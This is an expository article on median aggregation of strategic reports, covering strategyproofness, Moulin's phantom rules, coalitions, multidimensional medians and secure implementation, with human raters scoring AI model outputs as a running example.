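# Median aggregation of strategic reports: why it can make truth-telling the best choice, and why everyone may report the same value instead

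## What median aggregation is and what reporters may want

Median aggregation combines several people's numbers into one. Each person submits a number, called a report, and the organizer sorts the reports from lowest to highest and adopts the middle one. A committee can set a budget this way, a panel can settle on a forecast, and an AI developer can combine the scores that people give to a model's answers. Much of the interest in the rule comes from how it performs when reports are strategic, meaning that people choose them for their effect rather than because they match what they think.

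Suppose five raters score an answer from an AI system on a scale from 0 to 10. Each rater has an ideal value, the final score they most want the answer to get, and the five ideal values are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9. If everyone reports their ideal value, the mean is 28/5 = 5.6 and the median is 5. The median has the smallest total distance to the five ideal values (11 points, against 11.6 for the mean). The mean has the smallest total of squared distances (33.2, against 35 for the median), so faraway values affect it more than they affect the median.

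With an even number of reports, there is no single middle one. If the rater at 9 drops out, 4 and 5 share the middle. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, mention several ways to handle this: pick one of the two by a fixed criterion (such as always taking the lower), accept every value between them, or choose at random. We can use the lower one, 4 in this case, as the median.

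### Galton and Black

In a letter to *Nature*, the English scientist Francis Galton (1907) proposed that juries openly adopt the median when they estimate damages, and councils when they estimate grants. One reason was that a majority's own estimates imply that any other value is too high or too low. Among the five raters, for example, those at 2, 4 and 5 all find 5.6 too high. Galton also pointed out that removing one report shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking, but can shift the mean of a small group a great deal. Karl Pearson's biographical chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes a blunter version, in which the average gives "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness".

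Galton had already described a way to estimate a committee's median from shows of hands in 1899. The chair names two sums, the members vote on whether the right figure lies below, between or above them, and someone fits a normal curve to the shares. If 40% vote for less than 100 and 80% for less than 500, the estimated median is 193. Galton suggested checking this with a second vote on two nearby sums, under an "honourable understanding" that members would stick to their first opinion. The method relied on honest voting, because a member who favoured 150 could lower the estimate by voting for "less than 100".

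Galton's best-known data, 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox in a competition at a livestock show, support the median less than one might expect. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the working papers and corrected several slips. The corrected median guess was 1,208 pounds, while the mean guess and the true weight were both 1,197. One contest is little evidence of which is more accurate in general, and Galton's argument was mainly about how much influence each voter should have. The competitors also had no reason to try to influence the group's median or mean, since the prizes went to the most successful individual guesses.

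The economist Duncan Black (1948) arrived at the median through the theory of committees. He considered an odd number of members voting on motions that lie along a line, where each member has one favourite position and likes motions less the further they are from it on either side. Vlek's *Duncan Black* states the resulting theorem, that the committee will adopt the median motion. Among the five raters, those at 2, 4 and 5 prefer 5 to 6, and those at 5, 8 and 9 prefer 5 to 4. The value 5 therefore wins both votes three to two, and it beats every other value by at least that margin.

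### How a rater can move the mean

The mean of the five scores is 5.6. The rater at 8 finds this too low and can raise it to 6.0 by reporting 10. The rater at 2 finds it too high and can lower it to 5.2 by reporting 0. Neither misreport changes the median. The table shows these two cases and a third, in which the rater at 5 tries the same thing.

| What happens | Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
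| Everyone is truthful | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 5.6 | 5 |
| The rater at 8 reports 10 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 9 | 6.0 | 5 |
| The rater at 2 reports 0 | 0, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 5.2 | 5 |
| The rater at 5 reports 2 | 2, 4, 2, 8, 9 | 5.0 | 4 |

The rater at 5 benefits most from the mean. The other four reports add up to 23, so a report of 2 brings the mean to 5, which is what this rater wanted. Under the median, the same misreport gives a result of 4, which leaves the rater worse off than the truth would.

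Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give practical examples of this. Some users of rating systems give a 0 or a 10 to pull the overall score towards their real opinion, and some weather forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain so that their forecast counts for more in a combined prediction. Dietrich and List note that whether people do this depends on how much they know about the others' judgments, and on whether they care only about the outcome or also about being truthful. They often don't need to know much, though. The rater at 8 only needs to know that the mean will land well below 8, not what anyone's exact score is.

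### Some terms from game theory

A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The mean is not strategyproof, as the three counterexamples in the table show. The median is strategyproof for the five raters, because a rater's misreport either leaves the median unchanged or moves it away from that rater's ideal value.

That claim requires the raters' preferences to be single-peaked, meaning that each rater has one ideal value and finds results worse the further they are from it on the same side. A rater whose ideal is 5 prefers 6 to 7, and 4 to 3. This rater could prefer either 4 or 7, since those values lie on opposite sides of 5 and someone might mind a score that is too high much more than one that is too low. A rater who wants the answer either thrown out with a 0 or held up as a model with a 10, and who thinks a middling score is useless, does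 not have single-peaked preferences.

A report is a dominant strategy for a rater if no other report would give that rater a better result, whatever the others report. Under the mean, the rater at 8 has no dominant strategy. If the other four are truthful, the best report is 10. If they all report 9, the best report is 4, which brings the mean to exactly 8. Under the median, reporting 8 is always at least as good as any other report. If the other four all report 9, for example, the median is 9 whatever this rater reports. A rule is strategyproof if telling the truth is a dominant strategy for every rater.

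A report is weakly dominated if some other report never gives the rater a worse result and sometimes gives a better one. Under the median, reporting 10 is weakly dominated by reporting 8 for the rater at 8. The two reports often lead to the same result. If the others report 2, 4, 5 and 9, the median is 5 either way. But if the others report 2, 4, 9 and 10, reporting 8 makes the median 8, while reporting 10 makes it 9, which is worse for this rater.

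A set of reports is a Nash equilibrium if no one can gain by changing only their own report. This is a weaker requirement than dominance, because each report only has to be a best choice given what the others actually report. Under the median, all five raters reporting truthfully is a Nash equilibrium, but so is all five reporting 7, because no rater can then change the median alone.

Under the mean, truthful reports are not an equilibrium in this example. The raters exaggerate until those at 2 and 4 report 0 and those at 8 and 9 report 10, while the rater at 5 reports 5. The mean is then 25/5 = 5. Four raters still dislike the result, but they can't exaggerate further because their reports are already at the ends of the scale.

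In this case strategic reporting under the mean happens to produce the median of the ideal values. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, show that the equilibrium result under an average is unique and follows a median formula that also includes numbers constructed from the voters' weights. Because of those extra numbers, the result can differ from the ordinary median. For example, if the ideal values are 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9, the strategic reports under the mean are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the result is 4. The median is 1, and it would be 1 whether the two raters at 9 were cranks or sensible people who disagreed with the other three. Those two raters would be better off with the mean, even when everyone reports strategically. Renault and Trannoy set out to study this kind of protection for a minority.

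### How ratings become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. In the version that Hao and Duan describe, the developer draws a batch of prompts and the model writes two answers to each. Human labellers then report a number between 0 and 1 for each pair, where a number near 1 means the first answer is very probably better. The developer combines the labellers' numbers into one number per pair, and Hao and Duan describe a plain average as the current practice. Training on the resulting preference dataset makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones, without letting the model drift too far from an earlier reference version. The cycle then repeats with new prompts, in some projects every week. Labellers can also score answers from 0 to 10, in which case training favours the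 answers with higher scores. With either method, a labeller who shifts the combined number also shifts what the model learns.

### Caring about the result and caring about the reward

So far, we have assumed that raters care only about the value the rule adopts. Such raters are outcome-motivated reporters. The rater at 8, for example, wants the answer's score to be as close to 8 as possible and doesn't care whose report is the median.

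Now suppose the organiser pays a bonus to every rater whose report equals the median. The rater at 8 expects the others to report 2, 4, 5 and 9. The median, and so the adopted score, will be 5 whether this rater truthfully reports 8 or reports 5 instead, so an outcome-motivated rater has no reason to prefer either report. Only a report of 5 earns the bonus, so a reward-motivated reporter, who cares about pay, weight or standing that depends on being at or near the median, has a clear reason to report 5. The median's strategyproofness doesn't remove this incentive, because it concerns preferences over the adopted value, not the bonus.

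The two motives are easy to confuse. Hao and Duan introduce their labellers as people who want to pull the combined feedback towards their own preferences, which sounds outcome-motivated. In the mathematical model, however, each labeller maximises the total weight that the system gives them over all rounds. The link is plausible, since a labeller with more weight has more influence later. But a labeller may have to misreport their preference now to get that weight, and a result about people who seek weight does not automatically apply to people who want a particular score.

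Real raters may well want both to improve the adopted score and to match the median. If the rater whose honest score is 8 thinks their report has a fair chance of being the median, reporting 8 could improve the adopted score, and a small bonus for matching the median may not be enough to change their report. But if the rater is sure the median will be 5 whatever they report, they can't improve the adopted score, and even a tiny bonus is enough to make them report 5.

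## Why truth is the best report when people care about the result

Without the bonus, the five raters care only about the score the rule adopts. None of the three misreports in the earlier table helped under the median. No misreport helps under any other set of reports either, and the proof is short.

### The proof

Suppose the number of raters is odd. Let p be any one rater's ideal value, and let m be the median when that rater reports p. The others can report anything, honest or not.

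If p equals m, the rater already has their favourite result, so no misreport can improve on it.

If p is below m and the rater reports some other value no higher than m, the median doesn't change, because there are still as many reports above m as before and no more below it. If the rater instead reports a value above m, one report moves from below m to above it, so the median stays the same or rises. A rater with single-peaked preferences likes a higher result less, because it is further from p on the same side.

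If p is above m, the same argument applies with "higher" and "lower" swapped, so every misreport either leaves the result unchanged or moves it further below p. Weymark (2011) goes through the same three cases for a much larger family of rules in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*.

When the others report 2, 4, 5 and 9, a rater whose ideal is 8 can only move the median within the range from 4 to 5, the others' two middle reports. Reporting 4 or less makes the median 4, reporting 5 or more makes it 5, and a report between 4 and 5 becomes the median itself. The rater likes 5 best among these results and gets it by reporting 8 truthfully. Weymark proves more generally that, for someone with single-peaked preferences, the best point in an interval is the median of the interval's two ends and the person's ideal value. A truthful report produces that median,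 so it gives the rater the best result within their reach.

The proof shows only that a rater never does worse by reporting truthfully than by reporting something else. Other reports often do just as well, so the same rule can have other equilibria.

### Why the strength of preferences doesn't matter

The proof doesn't depend on how a rater compares results on opposite sides of the ideal value, or on how much worse one result is than another. For the rater at 8, the best report is 8 whether they find 4 slightly worse than 5 or disastrous.

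Raters with single-peaked preferences can still differ in many ways. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), there are 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings of m options along a fixed line. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has 11 options and therefore 1,024 such rankings. Of these, 252 have 5 at the top, and they differ only in how they interleave the values below 5 with the values above it. The organiser needs to know only that a rater's top value is 5, not which of the 252 rankings the rater has.

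The argument depends on the rule selecting the report at a fixed place in the ranking. The lowest, the second highest or any other fixed place would work as well as the middle. With an even number of raters, taking the lower of the two middle reports is also strategyproof. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that taking the point halfway between them is not. Suppose the ideal values are 2, 4, 5 and 8. The halfway point is 4.5, and the rater at 5 can raise it to exactly 5 by reporting 6, because averaging even two reports brings back the problem with the mean.

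### Coalitions

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) defines a group manipulation as a joint misreport that leaves every member better off. Under the median, no group of raters has one when everyone has single-peaked preferences and would otherwise report truthfully, just as no rater can gain by misreporting alone.

Suppose a coalition wants to raise the median from m. Anyone whose ideal is m or lower would be worse off, so every member must have an ideal above m. But m is the median of the truthful reports, so more than half of the raters have ideals at or below m. These raters are outside the coalition and still report the truth, which keeps the median from rising above m. The same argument rules out lowering it.

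Two of the five raters, at 8 and 9, want a score above 5. If they both report 10, the median stays at 5 because the other three report 2, 4 and 5. They would need one of those three to join them, but raising the median would move the score further from what any of the three wants.

The requirement that every member gains is important. If the rater at 9 pays the rater at 5 to report 9, the reports become 2, 4, 8, 9 and 9, and the median rises to 8. The rater who took the money gets a worse score but presumably thinks the payment is worth it. The proof also assumes one report per person. If the raters at 8 and 9 each open a second account and report 10 from it, there are seven reports and the median is again 8. An organiser who relies on this result has to prevent both side payments and duplicate accounts.

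### Moulin's theorem and phantom reports

The median is one of many strategyproof rules. The economist Hervé Moulin found the whole family, in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). His theorem concerns rules with three properties: they are strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, they treat all reporters alike, and they are Pareto efficient, meaning that they never adopt a value when everyone would prefer some other one. For n reporters, these are exactly the rules of the form

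result = median(r₁, …, rₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where r₁ to rₙ are the reports and a₁ to aₙ₋₁ are numbers that the organiser fixes in advance. Economists call the fixed numbers phantoms, because they work like the reports of voters who don't exist. Phantoms don't disturb the proof above, since it allowed the other reports to be anything at all. The organiser does have to choose them without looking at the real reports.

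With five raters there are four phantoms, and the result is the fifth lowest of the nine numbers. The table shows the result for four sets of phantoms when the raters' ideal values are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9.

| Phantoms | All nine numbers in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 5 |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 8 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7 |
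| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9 | 5 |

Two phantoms at 0 and two at 10 cancel out, so the result is the ordinary median. Moving one phantom from 0 to 10 shifts the result up by one place among the real reports, from 5 to 8. Putting all four phantoms at 7 makes 7 the default, and the result differs from 7 only if all five raters report values above it or all five report values below it.

The phantoms are easiest to interpret when every rater takes an extreme position. If one rater reports 10 and the other four report 0, the result is the lowest phantom. If two report 10, it is the second lowest, and so on. The organiser's choice of phantoms therefore determines how far one, two, three or four people at the top can move the score when everyone else is at the bottom. Under the ordinary median, the score stays at 0 with two people at the top and jumps to 10 with three. With phantoms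 at 2, 4, 6 and 8, each additional person moves the score by 2 points.

With these evenly spaced phantoms, the median approximates the mean. In the earlier example with ideal values of 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9, the result is 4, which is close to the truthful mean of 4.2 and equal to the mean after everyone had exaggerated. Renault and Trannoy's median formula for strategic voting under an average explains the match, since with equal weights its extra numbers are these same phantoms. An organiser who worries about the two raters at 9 can therefore give them the same protection as the mean does, while everyone reports honestly.

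More rules are strategyproof if the theorem's conditions are relaxed. Without Pareto efficiency, Weymark's version allows n + 1 phantoms. With five raters, six phantoms at 7 would fix the score at 7 whatever the raters report, which is strategyproof but useless. Without equal treatment, a rule can have a separate parameter for every possible subset of raters, or 32 parameters for five people. Some rules with sudden jumps in the result also become strategyproof if the organiser knows that raters judge results purely by their distance from the ideal, so that a score 2 points too high is exactly as bad as one 2 points too low (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010, *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*).

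Moulin considered only rules that ask raters for their ideal values. Asking for their full rankings instead would not help, because Weymark shows that any strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule depends only on the ideal values.

### How the median avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule can produce at least three different results and people may rank those results in any order, then the rule is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins. The median may seem to contradict this theorem, because it has no dictator and can produce any value on the scale, yet it can make truth the best report.

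There is no contradiction, because the theorem requires the rule to work for every possible ranking, and single-peakedness excludes most of them. Only 1,024 of the 39,916,800 possible strict rankings of the scores from 0 to 10 are single-peaked.

Majority votes show most clearly what these exclusions achieve. With an odd number of people and single-peaked preferences, Black's theorem guarantees that the median beats every other value in a head-to-head vote. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* includes a short proof that a rule that picks such a winner is strategyproof, as long as one always exists. Suppose 5 is the winner and some rater would rather have 8. A majority that doesn't include this rater prefers 5 to 8. Whatever the rater reports, that majority still prefers 5, so 8 can't win.

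Now suppose there are three raters and only the scores 2, 5 and 9. The first rater ranks them 2, 5, 9 from best to worst, the second ranks them 5, 9, 2, and the third ranks them 9, 2, 5. Two of the three prefer 2 to 5, two prefer 5 to 9, and two prefer 9 to 2. No score beats both of the others, so the proof does not apply. The truthful median is 5, but the third rater prefers 2 to 5 and can make 2 the median by reporting it.

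### What happens without single-peakedness

The third rater likes 5 less than either 2 or 9, even though 5 lies between them. The survey calls this a valley. Such preferences can be rational. Someone judging how much money to put into a project might think full funding is best, a small pilot second best, and half the money a waste.

The same thing happens with five raters. Suppose one of them ranks 9 first, 2 second and 5 last, and the others report 2, 2, 5 and 9. If this rater reports 9, the median is 5, their worst result. If they report 0, the reports in order are 0, 2, 2, 5 and 9, and the median is 2. As in the proof, the misreport moves the result further from the rater's ideal value, but this rater prefers 2 to 5 and so benefits from misreporting.

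Any valley in a rater's preferences can make a false report the better choice. Suppose a rater's favourite is 9 and they prefer 2 to 5. If half of the others report 2 and half report 5, the median is 5 when the rater reports truthfully but 2, which they prefer, when they report 2. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) uses a similar construction for the rules that adopt the lowest or the highest report. It proves that both rules are strategyproof only if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, so a better proof could not remove that assumption.

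A rater must know most of the other reports to exploit a valley safely. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, calls a misreport safe if, given the reports the rater already knows, it can never turn out worse than the truth and sometimes turns out better. Under the median with an odd number n of reporters, a rater needs to know at least (n + 1)/2 of the other reports to have a safe misreport. For five raters, that is three of the other four.

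Suppose the rater in the example knows that three of the other reports are 2, 2 and 5. The median of the five reports cannot be 9, because three of them are below 9. Telling the truth would give a median from 2 to 5, depending on the last report, while reporting 0 would guarantee a median of 2. If the rater knows only about the two reports of 2, the other two raters might both report 9. Telling the truth would then make the median 9, the rater's favourite, while reporting 0 would make it 2.

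Yoshimura proves that when n is odd, no other rule in Moulin's family does as well on this measure as the ordinary median. The number of reports a rater must know is one more than the number of phantoms at the top or bottom of the scale, whichever end has fewer. With five raters, the ordinary median has two phantoms at each end, so a rater must know three reports. The evenly spaced phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8 have none at either end, so knowing one report can be enough. They protect minorities better, but they are riskier if some raters may have valleys.

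Whether three out of four is a lot to know depends on the setting. Raters who work alone and never see each other's scores will rarely know that much, but a panel that discusses its views before voting may know all of it. The median does much worse when rules are compared by the preferences for which a profitable misreport exists, regardless of how much the rater would have to know. Yoshimura notes that the ordinary median is among the most manipulable rules in the family by this measure.

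Coalitions can manipulate the result more easily when preferences can have valleys. Suppose three of the five raters rank 5 last because they think a middling score is useless. Two of them want a 0 and would settle for a 10, and the third wants a 10 and would settle for a 0. If they are truthful and the other two raters report 5, the result is 5. If all three report 0, the result is 0 whatever the others do. They can see that this rules out their worst result without knowing anyone else's report. Arribillaga and colleagues call this an obvious group manipulation. They show that if a rule always adopts a value that a majority reports, as the median does, coalitions smaller than half the group never have an obvious manipulation, but some bare majorities nearly always do.

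A median is unsuitable if everyone dislikes the middle. The survey covers the case in which each person has one worst value and prefers results further from it, as people might with the site of a polluting factory. Strategyproof rules for such preferences can choose between only two results, so the organiser could instead hold a majority vote between 0 and 10.

### Reporting several numbers at once

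Raters often report more than one number. Suppose they report, on scales from 0 to 10, how much detail and how many examples a model's answers should contain. The obvious extension of the median is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the detail reports and the median of the example reports separately.

This stays strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked on each scale and separable, meaning that what a rater wants on one scale doesn't depend on the result on the other. The original proof then applies to each scale by itself. It also covers raters who want the result as close as possible to their ideal point in straight-line distance, since moving further away on either scale increases that distance. Border and Jordan (1983), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters*, prove a converse, that when preferences are separable, any strategyproof rule that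 can produce every result must consist of a separate one-dimensional rule for each scale.

Separability is easy to violate, though. Suppose a rater would like 5 for both detail and examples but mainly wants answers to stay readable, and so wants less detail if the answers will be full of examples. This rater's dissatisfaction is (d − 5)² + (e − 5)² + 1.5(d − 5)(e − 5), where d is detail and e is examples. Two other raters report 0 and 10 for detail, and both report 9 for examples. The result for examples is then 9 whatever our rater reports, and the result for detail is whatever our rater reports. Truthfully reporting 5 for detail gives a dissatisfaction of 16, while reporting 2 gives 7.

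A more sophisticated rule would not solve this problem. Border and Jordan show that once such interactions are possible, strategyproofness in several dimensions leads to dictatorship, even if everyone's dissatisfaction follows a quadratic formula like this one. The practical remedy is to choose scales that raters can judge independently, such as total length and the share of it given to examples.

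Even with separable preferences, the coordinate-wise median does not protect against coalitions. Suppose three raters have the ideal points (2, 8), (8, 2) and (2, 2) and care about straight-line distance. The truthful result is (2, 2), which is 6 points away from each of the first two raters' ideals. If those two both report (5, 5), the result is (5, 5), only about 4.2 points from each ideal. Each accepts a worse result on one scale because the improvement on the other more than makes up for it, a trade that is impossible when there is only one scale.

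The geometric median, a different extension, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported points. On a single scale, it is the ordinary median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug of war in which every rater pulls the result towards their reported point with the same force, and the result settles where the pulls cancel. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating further out in the same direction, because distance doesn't add force. But they can change the direction of their pull, and on a plane there are many possible directions.

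In their example, one rater is so far to the right that they always pull the result that way. Suppose a second rater is at (0, 0) and the third's ideal point is (0, 6). The three pulls cancel only when they are 120° apart, so if the third rater reports truthfully, the result is about (1.7, 3), roughly 3.46 from their ideal. If they report (0, 9) instead, the result moves to about (2.6, 4.5), exactly 3 from their ideal. Telling the truth leaves them about 15% further from their ideal than misreporting.

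That gain is modest, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in other arrangements the factor can be arbitrarily large. Those cases require the other reports to lie almost along one line and the rater's ideal point to be in a very particular place. When many people's reports come independently from the same smooth distribution, the possible gain very probably stays below a limit that depends on the distribution. The best misreports lean towards the dimension that divides people most, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues still suspect a vicious circle in which each misreport flattens the reports further and gives the next person more reason to misreport in the same way.

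For an odd number of people who care about straight-line distance on a plane, there is no better compromise between the two medians. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, cite a proof that every strategyproof, Pareto efficient rule that treats everyone alike is a coordinate-wise median for some choice of axes. The geometric median treats everyone alike and is efficient but isn't a coordinate-wise median, so it can't be strategyproof.

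Goel and Hann-Caruthers also calculate how much the strategyproof rule can increase the total distance from the result to everyone's ideal point. In the worst case, that total is √2 × √(n² + 1)/(n + 1) times the smallest possible total. This is about 12% above the minimum for three people and 20% for five, and it approaches 41% for large groups. No other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a better worst case. For a handful of raters on two separable scales, the extra distance seems acceptable in exchange for honest reports. The choice is harder when each report is a long list of reward-model parameters, which nobody could sensibly judge one at a time.

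## Why an identical report from everyone is also an equilibrium

When all five raters report 7, no single rater can change the median, because the other four reports keep it at 7. This is a common-report equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which everyone submits the same value, whatever they believe. If the raters' ideal values are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9, the result is 2 points above the true median of 5.

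The same argument works for every value on the scale, whatever the raters want, as long as there are at least three of them. With two raters and the lower report as the result, either rater can pull the result down alone. If five raters all report 10, the result is 10, even if they would all prefer 9.

Truth is still a dominant strategy, but when the other four all report 7, every other report does just as well. Under the mean, five reports of 7 are not an equilibrium, because the rater at 2 can lower the result to 5.6 by reporting 0. Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* finds that on a single scale the mean has one equilibrium, which is always Pareto efficient, while the median has many, including inefficient ones.

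Suppose three raters have the ideal values 2, 5 and 9 and may report only those three numbers, which gives 27 possible sets of reports. *Secure Implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2003) analyses a game with this structure and finds five equilibria besides the truthful one. In three of them, the result is still the true median of 5. Either everyone reports 5, or one of the raters at 2 and 9 reports 5 while the other two raters report truthfully. In the remaining two equilibria, everyone reports 2 or everyone reports 9, so the result is wrong.

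Other strategyproof rules have the same problem. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024) examines the uniform rule, which divides a fixed amount among people with single-peaked preferences. In one case, 8.6% of all possible sets of reports were equilibria, and only 39% of those equilibria gave the intended result. In another case, 27% were equilibria, and all of them gave the intended result.

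### Secure implementation

*Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007), the published version of the 2003 paper, examines which rules have no equilibria that produce the wrong result. A procedure securely implements a rule if, whatever people's preferences are, everyone has a dominant strategy, playing these strategies produces the result that the rule prescribes, and every Nash equilibrium also produces that result. People then don't need to predict each other's reports, and even an untruthful equilibrium gives the prescribed result.

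Saijo and colleagues prove that a rule can be securely implemented exactly when it is strategyproof and has what they call the rectangular property. Let p be the true preferences, r any set of reports, and f(r) the result. Let f(pᵢ, r₋ᵢ) be the result when person i alone switches to the truth, and let uᵢ measure how much person i likes a result. The rectangular property is then:

if uᵢ(f(r)) = uᵢ(f(pᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) for every person i, then f(r) = f(p).

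The rectangular property requires that if each person would be exactly as happy after switching to the truth while everyone else's reports stayed the same, then the result is already the truthful one. For a strategyproof rule, this rules out wrong equilibria. In an equilibrium, no one can do better by switching to the truth, and under a strategyproof rule, no one can do worse. So everyone is indifferent, and the rectangular property guarantees the truthful result.

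The property has two parts. The first is non-bossiness, which means that no one can change the result without changing how much they like it. The median satisfies this because any misreport that changes the result makes it worse for the rater. The second is the outcome-rectangular property, which requires that if no rater acting alone would change the result by switching to the truth, then everyone switching together must not change it either.

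The median fails the second part. Suppose five raters all have an ideal of 5 but all report 7. No single rater can change the median by switching to 5, but if all of them switch, it drops from 7 to 5. Saijo and colleagues use essentially this example and note that the rule of adopting the lowest report fails in the same way.

Asking for something other than a single number would not help. If any procedure securely implements a rule, then simply asking people for their preferences and applying the rule does so too. An organiser therefore has to look for a different rule, and for single-peaked preferences there is very little to find. Theorem 8 of the 2007 paper states that any securely implementable rule has a dictator on its range, meaning one person who always gets their favourite among the results the rule can produce. (A rule that always gives the same result satisfies this trivially.)

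The proof begins by finding the person who will turn out to be the dictator. Suppose a strategyproof rule can give results from 0 to 10. If everyone reports 0, the result is 0, and if everyone reports 10, it is 10. Suppose also that everyone wants 10 but reports 0. If no one could change the result by switching to 10 alone, the outcome-rectangular property would require the result to stay at 0 when everyone switches, but it is 10. So at least one person can change the result alone while everyone else still reports 0. The rest of the proof applies similar reasoning to other sets of reports to show that this person's power extends over the whole range.

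An organiser can use Moulin's phantoms to let a single rater change the result of some common reports without making anyone a dictator. With phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8, one rater can raise the result from 0 to 2 when everyone reports 0, or lower it from 10 to 8 when everyone reports 10. But no single rater can change the result when everyone reports the same value from 2 to 8. With all four phantoms at 7, the only common report that no single rater can move is 7. That is harmless for our five raters, since 7 is also the truthful result under this rule. But if all five wanted a 9, they could still all report 7, and none of them could change the result alone.

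If people value results in money and the organiser can pay or charge them, some rules for single-peaked preferences have no wrong equilibria. Saijo and colleagues show this for Groves–Clarke mechanisms, which choose the value with the highest total benefit and make each person's payment depend on how the choice affects the others. Few committees or rating projects could run such a mechanism, because it requires knowing how much money each point on the scale is worth to each person.

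### Why these equilibria may not matter much

Theorem 8 does not distinguish plausible Nash equilibria from implausible ones. That seems too strict for practical use, since the equilibrium at 7 requires five people to settle on reports that none of them has a good reason to make. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions*, argue that designing a rule to handle every Nash equilibrium is "unnecessarily pessimistic" because some equilibria are implausible. There are at least three reasons to think common reports are implausible for outcome-motivated reporters under the median.

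For each of our raters, telling the truth weakly dominates reporting 7. If the others report 2, 4, 8 and 9, for example, the rater whose honest report is 5 gets a median of 5 by telling the truth and 7 by reporting 7. A rater with any doubt about what the others will do should therefore report the truth.

The strength of this reason depends on the amount of doubt. Suppose the rater at 5 sees a 99% chance that the others will all report 7 and a 1% chance that they will be truthful. Telling the truth then brings the result closer to 5 by an average of 0.02 points. That is enough for a perfectly rational rater who cares only about the result, but a real person may not notice it, and even a small reward for being at the median could outweigh it.

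The evidence on whether people avoid weakly dominated reports is mixed. In *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018), Velez and Brown conclude from experiments that an equilibrium can't always be dismissed just because it uses weakly dominated strategies. They also consider people who make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would hurt them more, and ask what happens as mistakes become rare. But under a strategyproof rule where truth is essentially the only dominant strategy, such as the median, this behaviour can approach a wrong equilibrium only in extreme information conditions, for example if everyone knows everyone else's preferences for certain. A panel whose members know each other's views well may come close to that, but raters who have never met won't.

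If the raters whose ideal values are 2, 4 and 5 switch to truthful reports together, the reports become 2, 4, 5, 7 and 7. The median falls from 7 to 5, which all three prefer. Whenever a common report differs from the median of the ideal values, some majority can gain in this way.

*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) makes this precise with strong equilibria, which are sets of reports where no group of raters can all benefit by changing their reports together. Under the median, every strong equilibrium produces the median of the ideal values, but the individual reports can be far from truthful. For example, 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 is a strong equilibrium for our five raters, and only the rater who reports 5 is telling the truth.

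Louis and colleagues call the many equilibria largely a theoretical artifact. To reach the equilibrium at 7, all five raters must somehow work out that the others will report 7, while the three who would gain from leaving it together must fail to coordinate. This is a good objection if the raters can talk. If they can't, the three can't agree to switch together, and the equilibrium is implausible only to the extent that the raters had no way to converge on 7.

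They may not need an agreement, though. Suppose the raters at 2 and 4 switch to truthful reports one after the other. Neither is worse off, because the median stays at 7 each time. The reports are then 2, 4, 7, 7 and 7, and the rater at 5 now has a clear reason to report truthfully, since doing so moves the median to 5.

**Honesty.** Suppose a rater finds lying slightly unpleasant, and this costs them some small amount c whenever they report anything other than their ideal value. Let u(truth) be how much they like the result after a truthful report and u(lie) how much they like it after some false report, with the others' reports held fixed. Because the median is strategyproof, u(truth) is at least as large as u(lie). Therefore

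u(truth) ≥ u(lie) > u(lie) − c.

If a rater has even a slight preference for honesty, telling the truth under the median is strictly better than any lie, whatever the others report. If every rater has this preference, the only equilibrium is the truthful one. The preference can be as small as we like because lying gains the rater nothing. Under the mean, the rater at 8 gains 0.4 points by exaggerating, so a preference for honesty must be worth more than that to prevent the lie.

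*Strategy-Proof Mechanism Design with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Nishizaki, 2018) reports Saporiti's general version of this result: with partially honest people, a rule can be securely implemented exactly when it is strategyproof. Partially honest people tell the truth whenever doing so is among their best options, and under a strategyproof rule it always is.

The median can be wrong in equilibrium even when most raters are honest. Suppose the raters at 2, 8 and 9 are truthful, while those at 4 and 5 don't mind lying and both report 8. The reports are 2, 8, 8, 8 and 9, so the median is 8. If either liar alone switches to the truth, the median stays at 8, so this is an equilibrium, 3 points away from the true median of 5. A single rater who doesn't mind lying can't cause this problem, because if switching to the truth would change the result, it would also improve it for that rater.

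A rule can tolerate more such people when preferences are more lopsided. Nishizaki works out the limit for majority votes between two options. If 70 out of 100 voters prefer one option, it wins in every equilibrium as long as fewer than 20 voters are willing to vote untruthfully when their vote makes no difference, because at least 51 supporters still vote for it.

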